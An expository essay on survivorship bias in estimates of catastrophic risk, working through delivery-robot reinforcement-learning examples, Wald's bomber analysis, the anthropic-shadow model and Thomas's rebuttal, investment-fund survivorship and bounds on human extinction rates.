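# Survivorship bias in estimates of catastrophic risk learned from experience

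## How an agent's record comes to omit its own destruction

Survivorship bias is the error of treating data from the survivors as if it described the whole original group. It affects studies of investment funds, fossils and careers. It is extreme when an agent (a person, a company, a robot, a learning program) uses its own past to estimate how likely it is to be destroyed, because that past does not include its destruction. An agent that has survived a 1% risk of destruction a hundred times can have the same record as one that has never been at risk.

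*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a short route through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys it. Suppose 1,000 of these robots each attempt 100 trips. Each robot has a 0.99^100, or about 0.366, probability of completing them all, so about 366 robots survive. The survivors' pooled logs cover about 36,600 trips and contain no destructions, so a risk estimate based only on those logs would be zero per trip.

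The 634 destroyed robots attempted about 26,800 trips between them, some 42 each, counting the trips that ended them. The whole fleet therefore attempted about 63,400 trips, of which 634 ended in destruction, and 634 in 63,400 is the true 1%. (These are expected values. A real fleet would typically miss them by fifteen robots or so.)

Keeping the destroyed robots' logs is not enough to recover that figure. Suppose each robot uploads its log whenever it returns to the depot. The depot then has a record of every trip the destroyed robots made except their last, because they never came back to upload it. The file holds about 62,800 trips and, again, no destructions.

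| Logs on file | Trips | Destructions | Estimated risk per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot, every trip | 63,400 | 634 | 1% |
| Surviving robots only | 36,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Every robot, but without fatal trips | 62,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroyed robots only | 26,800 | 634 | 2.4% |

An investigator who sees only the wrecks makes the opposite mistake and puts the risk at more than twice its true value. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found a similar overstatement in data from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Of 2,018 events with a known outcome, 35 had deadlines still in the future and were in the data only because they had already happened. Including them raised the observed frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points, enough to make sound forecasts look too low. Selection by outcome can therefore bias estimates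 in either direction, and it leads to underestimates of catastrophic risk when the catastrophe removes the record.

### Terms, and how a learner uses a record

A *fatal outcome* is an event after which an agent records no more data. Bankruptcy, for example, can be a fatal outcome for a trader. The *hazard* is the probability of a fatal outcome in one step, given survival up to that step. For the robots, each trip is a step and the hazard is 1%, while the chance of destruction at some point in 100 trips is 63.4%.

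A *full record* holds data from every agent that started, including each destroyed agent's last step. A *survivor-only record* holds data only from agents that still exist when someone collects the data. Survivorship bias means treating a survivor-only record as a full one. The depot's uploaded logs come from every robot, but they are not a full record because they lack the destroyed robots' last steps. The bias mainly distorts the *tail estimate*, which is the estimate of how likely or how bad the rare worst outcomes are. The survivors' logs may still be accurate about how long a delivery takes.

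In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by acting. It observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the value of a state as the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The robot's destruction is an *absorbing state*, which the overview defines as one that leads only back to itself and gives zero reward.

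An agent without a model of its environment has to estimate values from experience, and the simplest way is to average. In the Monte Carlo methods described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, the agent runs many episodes, adds up the rewards that followed each visit to a state, and takes the mean of those sums. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, by the law of large numbers, this mean tends towards the expected value as returns accumulate. But the guarantee applies only to returns drawn from the process itself, not to returns that have first been filtered. Monte Carlo methods also revise their estimates only when an episode ends, so a learner housed inside the robot is destroyed before it can take the fatal trip into account.

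Omitting destroyed robots from the record can greatly affect a decision. In the example from Baumann and colleagues, a robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each time step. A completed trip takes 10 steps by the crowd route, for 90 points, or 20 steps by a safe route, for 80. After 100 trips, each robot that survived the crowd route has 9,000 points, while a robot on the safe route has 8,000. A learner that averages only over survivors will choose the crowd route.

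The full record reverses the choice. The average robot sent through the crowd completes only about 63 deliveries and collects about 5,650 points. The mean reward per attempted trip is nearly the same in both records (90 points in the survivors' logs, 89.1 in the full record), but the survivors' logs do not show the deliveries lost when robots were destroyed.

### Scarcity and selection

A record can lack a catastrophe simply because catastrophes are rare. If the hazard is lowered to 0.1% per trip, a robot completes 100 trips with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. About 90% of the records therefore contain no destruction because of scarcity alone, with nothing removed from the data. Most individual records are misleading, but the total for a fleet of 1,000 robots is still right, at about 95 destructions in 95,200 trips. The expected number of destructions is exactly 0.1% of the expected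 number of trips, and in that sense the estimate is unbiased over all robots. The analyst has to add up the counts before dividing. Averaging the robots' separate fractions would give about 0.5%, because a robot destroyed on its second trip, for example, contributes a fraction of one half.

Selection is a different fault, in which the event did occur, perhaps often, but the records that contained it no longer exist. You can't tell from a single clean log which of the two faults produced it.

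If the robot survives a rare harm, the harm will usually appear in its log once it has made enough trips. Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance of losing a parcel on each trip. After 100 trips, 90% of logs show no lost parcel. That share falls to 37% after 1,000 trips and below 1% after 5,000.

If the hazard is destruction rather than a lost parcel, every surviving robot's log shows zero destructions, whether it covers 100 trips or 5,000. Enlarging the fleet does not help. A million robots sent on 100 trips each at the original 1% hazard would leave survivors' logs covering 36.6 million trips without one destruction, and the extra data would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Longer missions also shrink the surviving record. If the original 1,000 robots attempted 500 trips each, six or seven would survive, and their logs would cover only about 3,300 trips, again with no destructions.

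Statisticians call this filter truncation. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (2026) describes it as a selection mechanism that determines which cases reach the training data. In its example, a model that ignores truncation substantially overestimates how long transplanted organs last in some patients. Censoring is milder because it leaves a partial record. If a robot is still intact after trip 100, its lifetime is censored, but an analyst can still use its log, which shows that it survived at least 100 trips. With truncation, the analyst has no log for the robot and may not know that one ever existed.

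Real data are often both scarce and biased by selection. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines programs that generate video of how a traffic scene will continue. Standard driving datasets contain few collisions. They are also biased by selection, because the drivers who record the data resolve most conflicts before they become crashes, so a risky moment in a log almost always ends safely. Collecting more data from the same careful drivers would mostly add more risky moments that ended safely.

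The test used 100 scenes from real accidents. Each model received the current camera image and the path of the car carrying the camera, and had to generate what came next. Starting from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes. In one of Vista's videos, a van on a collision course vanished. A model trained on both accident footage and routine driving generated the collision in 86% of the scenes, and generated false collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the same accident collection.

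The missing crashes may not explain all of this striking gap. The new model had trained on other footage from the collection that supplied the test scenes, and its training method also gave extra weight to surrounding road users. "Survivorship bias" fits this case more loosely than it fits the robots, because nobody deleted the logs of crashed cars and the data mainly lack dangerous interactions that nobody resolved in time.

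Selection can occur inside a learner even when it has every log. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes software agents that overestimate success because their memory stores successes selectively. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) identify a subtler version in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a robot to reach goals by using the places it later reached as positive examples.

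When a fall ends a run, the method draws its examples only from places reached before the fall, then gives this short run the same total weight as a long safe one. The data include the fall, but this averaging drops it. Two actions that lead to similar places can therefore receive similar scores, even if one is soon followed by a fall. Li and colleagues prove that this overestimates the value of actions, and that the overestimate grows as the run before failure gets shorter. Their correction restores the missing weight using only whether failure ended the run, and it improved survival across twelve simulated robot tasks.

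### Wald's bombers

A familiar example of selection comes from the Second World War. In the usual telling, American officers want to armour the parts of bombers that are most damaged on returning planes. The statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines, which show little damage on those planes, because planes hit there tend not to return. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts of this story. A later note by W. Allen Wallis, who had belonged to Wald's wartime research group, gives better support for the gist.

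Wald's memoranda survive, and they are more careful than the popular story about his work. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) gives a hypothetical example in which 359 of 400 planes return. On the returning planes, the engines make up 27% of the surface but have only 19% of the hits, while the fuselage makes up 35% of the surface and has 39% of the hits. Assuming that earlier hits do not weaken a plane, Wald calculates that a single hit downs it with probability 0.39 if it strikes the engines and 0.05 if it strikes the fuselage.

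The calculation needs the number of planes that set out and the distribution hits would have if no plane were ever lost, neither of which can be learned from the damage on returning planes. Wald assumes that hits would be distributed in proportion to area, and notes that one could also measure the distribution by firing dummy bullets. Without that distribution, the damage is ambiguous. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, the enemy may never hit the rest of the plane, or a hit anywhere else may always be fatal.

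A depot that kept no logs, but counted 1,000 robots out and 366 back after 100 trips, could still estimate the hazard. The hundredth root of 0.366 is 0.99, the chance of surviving each trip, which gives an estimated hazard of 1% per trip. This assumes that the hazard was constant and that every missing robot was destroyed on a trip. Even so, the depot would learn more about the danger from those two counts than from logs of the survivors' 36,600 trips.

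A surviving robot that knows only its own history has no record of fatal trips, and researchers disagree about whether it should correct its risk estimate for having survived. Its owner may be able to estimate the risk better if the logs pooled from all its robots include the fatal trips. The practical problem is to establish who can trust which record, and how to repair a record that omits fatal outcomes.

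## What conditioning on survival does to observed frequencies and losses

No delivery robot returned from a trip that destroyed it, so the frequency of destruction in the survivors' logs is zero. But many dangers destroy only some of the agents they strike, so survivors' logs include these dangers, though less often than they occurred. A short calculation gives the size of the shortfall.

### A single catastrophe

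The calculation comes from research on natural disasters that could end humanity. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses the example of a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have cut the human population to around 1,000. The paper calls the past catastrophes that observers could not find in their own history the "anthropic shadow", because the observers would not exist if those catastrophes had happened.

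In the model, an eruption of this size has probability P over some stretch of the past. Humanity survives with probability Q if the eruption happens, and with certainty if it does not.

The paper sets P, the probability of an eruption, at 0.5 and Q, the probability that the inhabitants survive one, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have no eruption and would keep their inhabitants. The other 500 would have one, and the inhabitants would survive on 50 of those. Geologists on the 550 inhabited planets would find evidence of an eruption on 50 of them, a frequency of 1/11, when the true probability is 1/2.

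In general, a fraction PQ of all histories contain both the event and survivors, and a fraction 1 − P contain survivors and no event. So:

frequency among survivors = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing the true probability P by this frequency gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

overconfidence ratio = (1 − P + PQ) / Q = P + (1 − P)/Q

In the example, this is 0.5 + 0.5/0.1, or 5.5. Because Q is in the denominator, the ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, unless the event was certain to happen.

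| Chance of surviving the event (Q) | Ratio if P = 50% | Ratio if P = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 500.5 | 990 |

The ratio grows as the event becomes rarer, approaching 1/Q. If P is 1, the ratio is 1, because every survivor has been through the event. In terms of odds, conditioning on survival simply multiplies the odds of the event by Q, so if Q is 0.1, even odds become 1 to 10. Ćirković had already published this model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) and noted that the frequency among survivors can never exceed P.

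A longer history does not shrink the gap. *Anthropic Shadow* extends the model to a series of periods, where the probability of surviving with k disasters on record is the binomial probability of k disasters multiplied by Q^k, so each extra disaster makes survival less likely. Over ten periods with P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, about 25 planets in 10,000 would keep their inhabitants. Those inhabitants would find 0.9 eruptions on average, while a full record would average five, which is still 5.5 times as many.

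### Losses of different sizes

Real dangers vary in severity. If a loss of size x has probability f(x) in one step, and the chance of surviving it is s(x), then survivors record a loss of size x with probability f(x)s(x) divided by the total of f(x)s(x) over all x. That total is the overall chance of surviving the step. The single catastrophe is the special case with two outcomes, "no event" with s = 1 and "event" with s = Q.

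Statisticians call the result a weighted distribution. Pavithradas and Rajesh (2026), in *How to detect a biased sample using the Rényi divergence measure?*, trace the idea to R. A. Fisher in 1934 and C. R. Rao in 1965. They warn that an analyst who doesn't know about the weighting will usually have an inconsistent estimator, one that may not approach the true value however much data the analyst collects.

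Suppose that an agent loses 1, 10 or 100 units in each step, with the probabilities in the table below.

| Loss | True probability | Chance of surviving it | Frequency among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 91.65% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 8.25% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |

The step destroys only 1.8% of agents, but the survivors record the largest loss about a tenth as often as it occurs, even though some agents survive it. They also record slightly too few losses of 10, which nine in ten agents survive, and slightly too many losses of 1.

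Near misses are a poor substitute for the deaths missing from the record. An agent that survives a loss of 100 can report a near miss, but nine others hit by the same loss do not survive to report it. Even harmless near misses can be undercounted if they happen mostly to agents in danger, because fewer of those agents survive. Suppose half of a robot fleet works in a safe district with no near misses. The other half works in a district where each trip has a 1% chance of destroying the robot and 10% of completed trips include a harmless near miss. If robots completed equal numbers of trips in each district, the overall near-miss rate would be 5%. After 100 trips, only 37% of the robots in the dangerous district remain, and the survivors' logs show near misses on 2.7% of trips.

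If the chance of survival falls steadily as losses grow, the whole record shifts towards small losses. Jauch, Barrientos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixture representations for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* that such a record is equivalent to a mixture of truncated ones, each missing every loss above a cut-off that varies at random. For the table, their formula gives a record in which about 10% of entries come from the true distribution, 81% from a version with every loss of 100 deleted, and 9% from a version with the losses of 10 deleted as well.

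The chance of survival need not fall steadily with severity, however. The impact at Chicxulub in Mexico, about 65 million years ago, helped to cause the mass extinction that made way for humans. Ćirković argues that either a larger or a smaller impact at that time would have prevented humans from existing today. On this account, conditioning on human survival excludes both, so human observers could find more catastrophes of the right size in their past than a typical planet has.

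An analyst who has the survivors' logs from a large fleet and knows s(x) from another source can recover the original frequencies by dividing each recorded frequency by s(x) and rescaling. In the table, this turns 0.10% back into 1%. But when s(x) is zero, the calculation is zero divided by zero, and no amount of survivor data can determine the original frequency.

An analyst cannot tell from the survivors' frequencies alone that a filter was at work, because the last column of the table could equally be the full record of a milder world. Pavithradas and Rajesh offer a test for biased samples, but it requires two assumptions from outside the sample. The analyst has to specify which weighting to test for, and their critical values assume that the data follow a Weibull distribution, a standard family for lifetimes.

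### Average losses and risk-averse objectives

The true mean loss in the example is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.8, with nothing added for destruction itself. Among survivors the mean is about 1.84. Nearly all of the fall comes from the losses of 100, whose contribution drops from 1 to 0.1. Insurance against all three losses at 2.5 per step would cost less than the average loss, but it would look overpriced to anyone using the survivors' figures. The same error makes the average growth rate in a record of wealth look higher than it is.

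The error is much larger in measures of the tail. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common measure in finance, is the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. In the full distribution, the worst 1% of cases are all losses of 100, so the CVaR at 1% is 100. Among survivors, only about a tenth of the worst 1% are losses of 100 and the rest are losses of 10, so the CVaR is about 19.

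An agent that minimises CVaR instead of the mean will accept risks it meant to avoid if it computes CVaR from survivors' data. For example, it would prefer this gamble to a certain loss of 25, but would take the certain loss if it used the true distribution.

The agent could sometimes correct for this by being more risk-averse, and an equivalent definition of CVaR shows when. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) describes CVaR at level α as the mean loss under the worst permitted reweighting of the outcomes. The reweighting may multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to one.

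At a level of 1%, the largest permitted factor is 100. This raises the probability of a loss of 100 from 1% to certainty in the true distribution, but only from 0.10% to about 10% in the survivors' distribution, which again gives 19. If the agent looks at the worst 0.1% of cases instead, the factor rises to 1,000 and the CVaR returns to 100. Greater risk aversion can therefore make up for thinning, but choosing the right level requires some idea of how severe the thinning was.

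Reweighting also requires the loss to appear in the data at least once. Over 100 steps, about 63% of unfiltered records would include a loss of 100, but only about 10% of survivors' records would. The other 90% of survivors' records would contain no loss of 100 to reweight.

Now suppose that nobody survives a loss of 100. Its recorded frequency is zero, and multiplying zero by a loss of any size still gives zero. The survivors' CVaR is 10 at the 1% level, and it remains 10 however small a fraction of worst cases the agent considers. Even an agent that plans only for the worst outcome in its data would plan for a loss of 10.

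*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves that minimising CVaR is equivalent to preparing for the worst errors, within a budget, in a model's probabilities of moving from one state to another. These errors multiply the probabilities already in the model, so the result does not cover a fatal transition that the model lacks.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) surveys models of sequential decisions in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent prepares for the worst case within a set of possibilities. A designer could include in that set some chance of a fatal transition that has never appeared in the data. The agent would then take the danger into account, but the designer would have to choose the transition's probability and the size of the loss without evidence from the survivors' data.

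### The missing craters

Ćirković and colleagues looked for evidence of survivorship bias in Earth's impact craters. They plotted the size of known craters against their age, using the 2010 Earth Impact Database, and pointed to a lack of large, recent ones. Chicxulub was the only clear outlier. They suggest that a very large recent impact would have left nobody to find its crater, but that life has had time to recover from older ones.

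The paper offers the plot as a possible illustration and calls the example highly simplified. The ages of many craters are uncertain. Erosion removes traces of old impacts, which is a separate selection effect that needs its own correction. Astronomers can also now search directly for asteroids near Earth. According to the paper, these searches are more important than crater counts for estimating the hazard.

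A bigger difficulty is that large impacts are rare. If impacts of some size happen once every 100 million years on average, there is about a 90% chance of finding none in the last 10 million years, even without a survival filter. The paper relies on the visible trend and does not test whether large, recent craters are scarcer than expected without the filter.

The Moon has no inhabitants for an impact to kill, so its craters could provide a comparison. In *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the impact records of the Moon, Mars and Jupiter show no sign of a heavy bias. Ćirković and colleagues had thought the Moon's record inadequate for now. Scientists cannot yet date a large set of lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period of heavy bombardment around 4 billion years ago. The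 crater plot is thus weak evidence that the filter has affected Earth's record, though the arithmetic of the filter does not depend on the plot.

### What the figure of 5.5 means

All of these calculations start from the true probability, P, and derive the frequency survivors should expect to find. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, survivors will on average find eruptions in 1/11 of the periods they examine. Real survivors instead know the frequency and want to estimate P from it.

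*Anthropic Shadow* moves quickly from one to the other, describing the ratio of 5.5 as showing that "the actual probability of such an event is 5.5 times our initial estimate". It also applies the limiting case, where Q is zero, to Hut and Rees's 1983 argument that particle accelerators were unlikely to set off a physical catastrophe, partly because Earth and the Moon had survived far more energetic natural collisions for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that estimates based on that long survival are completely unreliable for a catastrophe nobody could survive.

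The formula gives the expected frequency among survivors when P is known. Neither conclusion follows from it, because a survivor has to infer P from an observed frequency. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that a survivor should not apply the correction at all.

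## Whether a survivor should correct its estimate

Both sides agree that survivors' records contain fewer catastrophes than full records do, but they disagree about what a survivor should infer from its own record.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gives a false sense of security about events that could sterilise the planet, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has escaped. Such an event might strike a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and Earth might have been lucky so far. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) raise the same worry in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If humans could evolve only after 10 million years without an asteroid impact, every human would find such a period in the past, however common impacts were. Ćirković,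 Sandberg and Bostrom drew a similar conclusion from their volcano model.

Thomas replies that the force of evidence depends on how probable it is under each hypothesis, even if the person who has it could not easily have had different evidence. Long survival is much more probable if catastrophes are rare, so it is evidence that they are rare.

### From a coin to a volcano

Thomas's central case, Supervolcano, adapts the model in *Anthropic Shadow*. One person lives on Earth in each generation, and before each generation an eruption occurs with chance P. Jack, the nth person, knows that Q, the chance that life survives an eruption, is q. He finds that eruptions have occurred with frequency f and that none ended life. Thomas argues that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f. He reaches this conclusion by starting with a case about an ordinary coin and changing one feature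 at a time.

Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias n times and gets heads with frequency f. This result is most probable if the chance of heads is f, and the likelihood peaks more narrowly around f as n grows. Unless Jacob had ruled out values near f at the start, enough flips should make him confident that the chance is near f.

In the Barking Dog case, Jacob's dog watches the flips. Each time the coin lands heads, she barks with probability 1 − q. She never barks. If Jacob had not counted the heads, her silence would suggest that there were few of them. But he did count them, and there were fn. The chance of silence after fn heads is q^(fn) whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. The probability of everything Jacob has observed is therefore:

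[n! / ((fn)! (n − fn)!)] × P^(fn) × (1 − P)^(n − fn) × q^(fn)

To compare two values of P, Jacob divides the probability of his evidence under one by its probability under the other. The last factor is the same in both, so it cancels, and he should reach the same conclusion as he would without a dog.

The Martians case replaces heads with eruptions on Earth, and barking with extinction. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies Earth's record. She could have discovered that Earth's inhabitants had died out, but she finds that they are still alive. Her calculation is the same as Jacob's, so she should be confident that P is near f.

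Unlike Jill, Jack would not have existed if a fatal eruption had occurred. Thomas argues that this difference should not affect what Jack believes about P. Jack and Jill can know all the same facts about the history of both planets, including that Earth has an nth inhabitant. The main thing Jack knows that Jill does not is "I am Jack", and given what they both know, this is equally probable under every value of P.

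### Why both calculations can be right

The earlier ratio of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors of frequent eruptions find, but a survivor should not multiply the observed frequency by it. An example with two possible eruption rates shows why.

Suppose that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, and that the inhabitants survive one eruption in ten. The table shows what happens to 100,000 planets of each kind over 11 periods.

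| | Chance of eruption 1/2 | Chance of eruption 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 139 | 39,104 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

On the inhabited planets with the higher rate, an average of one period in 11 had an eruption. Exactly one eruption occurred on 39% of these planets, compared with 10% of the inhabited planets with the lower rate. Anyone who compared only those percentages would favour the higher rate.

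But hardly any planets with the higher rate still have inhabitants. Among planets whose inhabitants find exactly one eruption, those with the lower rate outnumber the others by about 72 to 1. Jack should therefore favour 1/11, the frequency he observed.

The ratio would be the same if eruptions killed nobody. In that case, 537 planets with the higher rate and 38,554 with the lower would have exactly one eruption on record. Extinction removes nine-tenths of each group and so leaves the ratio unchanged, which illustrates the cancellation of q^(fn). Thomas thinks those who argue for correcting the frequency commit base-rate neglect, because they consider what survivors typically find but forget how rare survivors are when the danger is high.

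The argument also covers eruptions that nobody could survive. Jack's observed frequency would then be zero, and he should be confident that P is close to zero. P is probably somewhat above zero, but so is the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

### How the reader got the record

Some survivors' records provide no evidence about the danger. In one of Thomas's examples, adapted from Bostrom, Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, which is little evidence of how many smaller fish there are. But if she knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is strong evidence that there are no small fish. In both versions she could not have caught a small fish, so that fact alone does not determine what she should conclude.

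In another example, David finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. He would presumably have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy, so their survival is little evidence for it. If he had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. The strength of the evidence depends on whether he chose people because they had survived or followed them from the start.

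The delivery robots make the difference easy to calculate. Suppose a company has 2,000 robots. Half work in districts with a hazard of 1% per trip and half in districts with a hazard of 0.01%, and no robot knows which kind of district it is in. Before its first trip, a robot should give each hazard a probability of 50%. It survives 100 trips with probability 0.366 at the higher hazard and 0.990 at the lower. After 100 safe trips, the probability that its hazard is 1% is:

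0.366 / (0.366 + 0.990) = 0.27

This figure is right for the survivors as a group. About 366 robots survive in the dangerous districts and 990 in the safe ones, so 27% of the 1,356 survivors face the higher hazard. Survivors that ignored their 100 safe trips and stayed at 50% would overstate the danger.

Suppose instead that 1,000 robots all work in the same district, and an analyst gives each hazard a probability of 50%. The analyst asks the depot for the log of some robot that has completed 100 trips. Hundreds of robots would have survived at either hazard, so the depot was practically certain to have such a log, and any such log would show no destruction. The analyst should therefore stay at 50%.

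If the analyst had picked one robot by serial number before the first trip, and that robot had returned from all 100, the answer would be 27%, even though the log would be identical. Between these cases, the answer depends on the size of the fleet. If each robot survives all 100 trips with probability s, a fleet of N robots leaves at least one survivor with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An analyst who asked for "some survivor" should therefore answer about 37% for a fleet of two and 47% for a fleet of five.

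*How to Select Observers* (2020) makes a similar distinction between being a member of a group and picking a member, and finds that selection effects tend to arise with picking. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of inference applies to any entities whose selection is uncertain, and that observers have no special role in it. For a robot's log, at least, how the analyst obtained it is a factual question that someone at the depot can answer.

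### Surviving investment funds

Finance has a well-developed version of the same result. Funds that perform badly tend to close, so an investor choosing among existing funds sees only survivors. In *Inference About Survivors*, Stambaugh (2011) asks how much an investor should mark down a surviving fund's past returns.

In Stambaugh's first example, a fund survives if its total return over ten years is better than −10%. Before seeing any returns, the investor considers every expected annual return between −20% and 20% equally likely. Stambaugh simulated many such funds. Survivors whose true expected return was 5% had an average recorded return of 6.3%, an upward bias of 1.3 percentage points. Yet among survivors whose recorded average was 5%, the true expected return was also 5% on average. An investor can already tell from the recorded returns that the fund cleared the threshold, so learning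 that it survived adds no information.

The 6.3% is what a fund with a known expected return will typically show if it survives. The investor instead wants to estimate the expected return from a surviving fund's record, and for that the recorded average needs no correction. The same distinction applied in the volcano example.

The conclusion changes when the fate of other funds provides information about the survivor's expected return. Suppose there are two funds and only the better performer survives. If their expected returns are unrelated, the survivor's recorded average is still the right estimate. If the investor knows that both funds have the same expected return, the survivor was probably lucky, and its recorded average overstates that return by 2.7 points.

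Studies of fund performance often measure survivorship bias as the gap between the average return of surviving funds and that of all funds. Stambaugh cites estimates of roughly 2 to 3 percentage points a year for hedge funds. Subtracting that figure from one fund's record generally corrects too much. It is appropriate only if all funds have the same expected return and the investor knows nothing beforehand about that return.

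In an illustration with four surviving and four dead hedge funds, Stambaugh estimated alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to general market factors does not explain. If an investor was sure that all eight funds had the same alpha but had no idea what it was, taking the dead funds into account lowered the estimate from 1.5% to −1.7% a year. The effect was generally smaller when the investor allowed the funds' alphas to differ more.

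The same holds for robots. Suppose a robot has survived 100 trips and puts the probability of the higher hazard at 27%. It then learns that one other robot attempted 100 trips and did not come back. If the two worked in the same district, the probability rises to 96%. If they worked in different districts with independent hazards, it stays at 27%. A survivor that shares its danger with others should therefore give a lot of weight to how many others there were.

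### Human extinction and the age of the Earth

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how much selection could distort humanity's own record. They first calculated a bound on the extinction rate without correcting for selection. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they treated that rate as an upper bound.

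They then added a step they call observerhood, the point at which a species can study its own record of survival. Their adjusted calculation assumes that humans reached this step before going extinct, and uses only what the 200,000 years add to that. If observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate, the bound rises by a factor of only about 1.2, however low that rate is.

In a very dangerous world, the few species that become observers before going extinct tend to do so early. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years and would normally take a million years to become observers. The few that become observers in time do so after only about 1,000 years, so their records are short. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a world.

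The record of human survival stops being evidence of low risk only if observers take a fixed, or nearly fixed, time of about 200,000 years to emerge. Every species of observers would then have a long record, even in a dangerous world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but had appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing does not look fixed.

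Thomas thinks the adjustment is a mistake even in the fixed-time model. Humans were less likely to become observers if extinction rates were high, so the fact that they did is evidence of a low rate. The adjustment discards this evidence by taking their becoming observers for granted. When the evidence is included, the likelihood is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species that survives for t years has become an observer by then. That chance does not depend on μ, so it cancels, as q^(fn) did.

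In practice this leaves little disagreement about the bound, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the only models in which their adjustment matters much. They also check the bound against evidence that depends less on human survival, such as the fossil record of other mammals and the 1.7 million years that *Homo erectus* survived. They think even a machine would face the question of whether to adjust its estimate, if its ability to make one were correlated with the quantity it was estimating.

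Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence free of selection. No planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and astronomers would still be here to notice if Mars had. This does not help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of space that would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. They dealt with that danger by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They inferred from this, with 95% confidence, that the average time between such events is more than 2.5 billion years.

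On Thomas's view, they did not need the indirect argument. This region of space has survived for 13.7 billion years, and that alone gives a stronger bound of about 4.5 billion years by a comparable standard.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, makes a different objection, which does not depend on whether survivors should correct their estimates. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If such catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to last long enough for observers to evolve. The Earth's formation date is then no evidence of how often such catastrophes happen.

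Kent's point is correct for asteroids but weaker for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not planets had formed there. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version, and they rely on the formation date chiefly for vacuum decay. Kent also disputes their claim that the risk of an accelerator destroying the Earth is at most one in a trillion per year. They assume that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, but the most cautious assumptions support a factor of only ten. Kent does not find even a one-in-a-trillion risk reassuring, because all future generations are at stake.

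### Assumptions about who one is

Thomas's argument is most contestable where it moves from the dog to the Martians. Unlike a dog's bark, a fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and that number is relevant on some theories of self-locating belief (belief about which person one is, or when one lives).

Suppose Jacob knows that he is a person but not which one, and that the world contains either 10 people or 100. He then learns that he is Jacob. This was about ten times as probable in the smaller world, so he should become more confident that the world is the smaller one. If a coin flip had decided the world's size, his confidence in heads could match the coin's known chance either before or after he learned who he was, but generally not both. Thomas thinks it should match afterwards, because people ordinarily know who they are when they reason about chances, and is willing to accept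 whatever this implies for someone with no idea who they are. Thomas expects this choice to be controversial.

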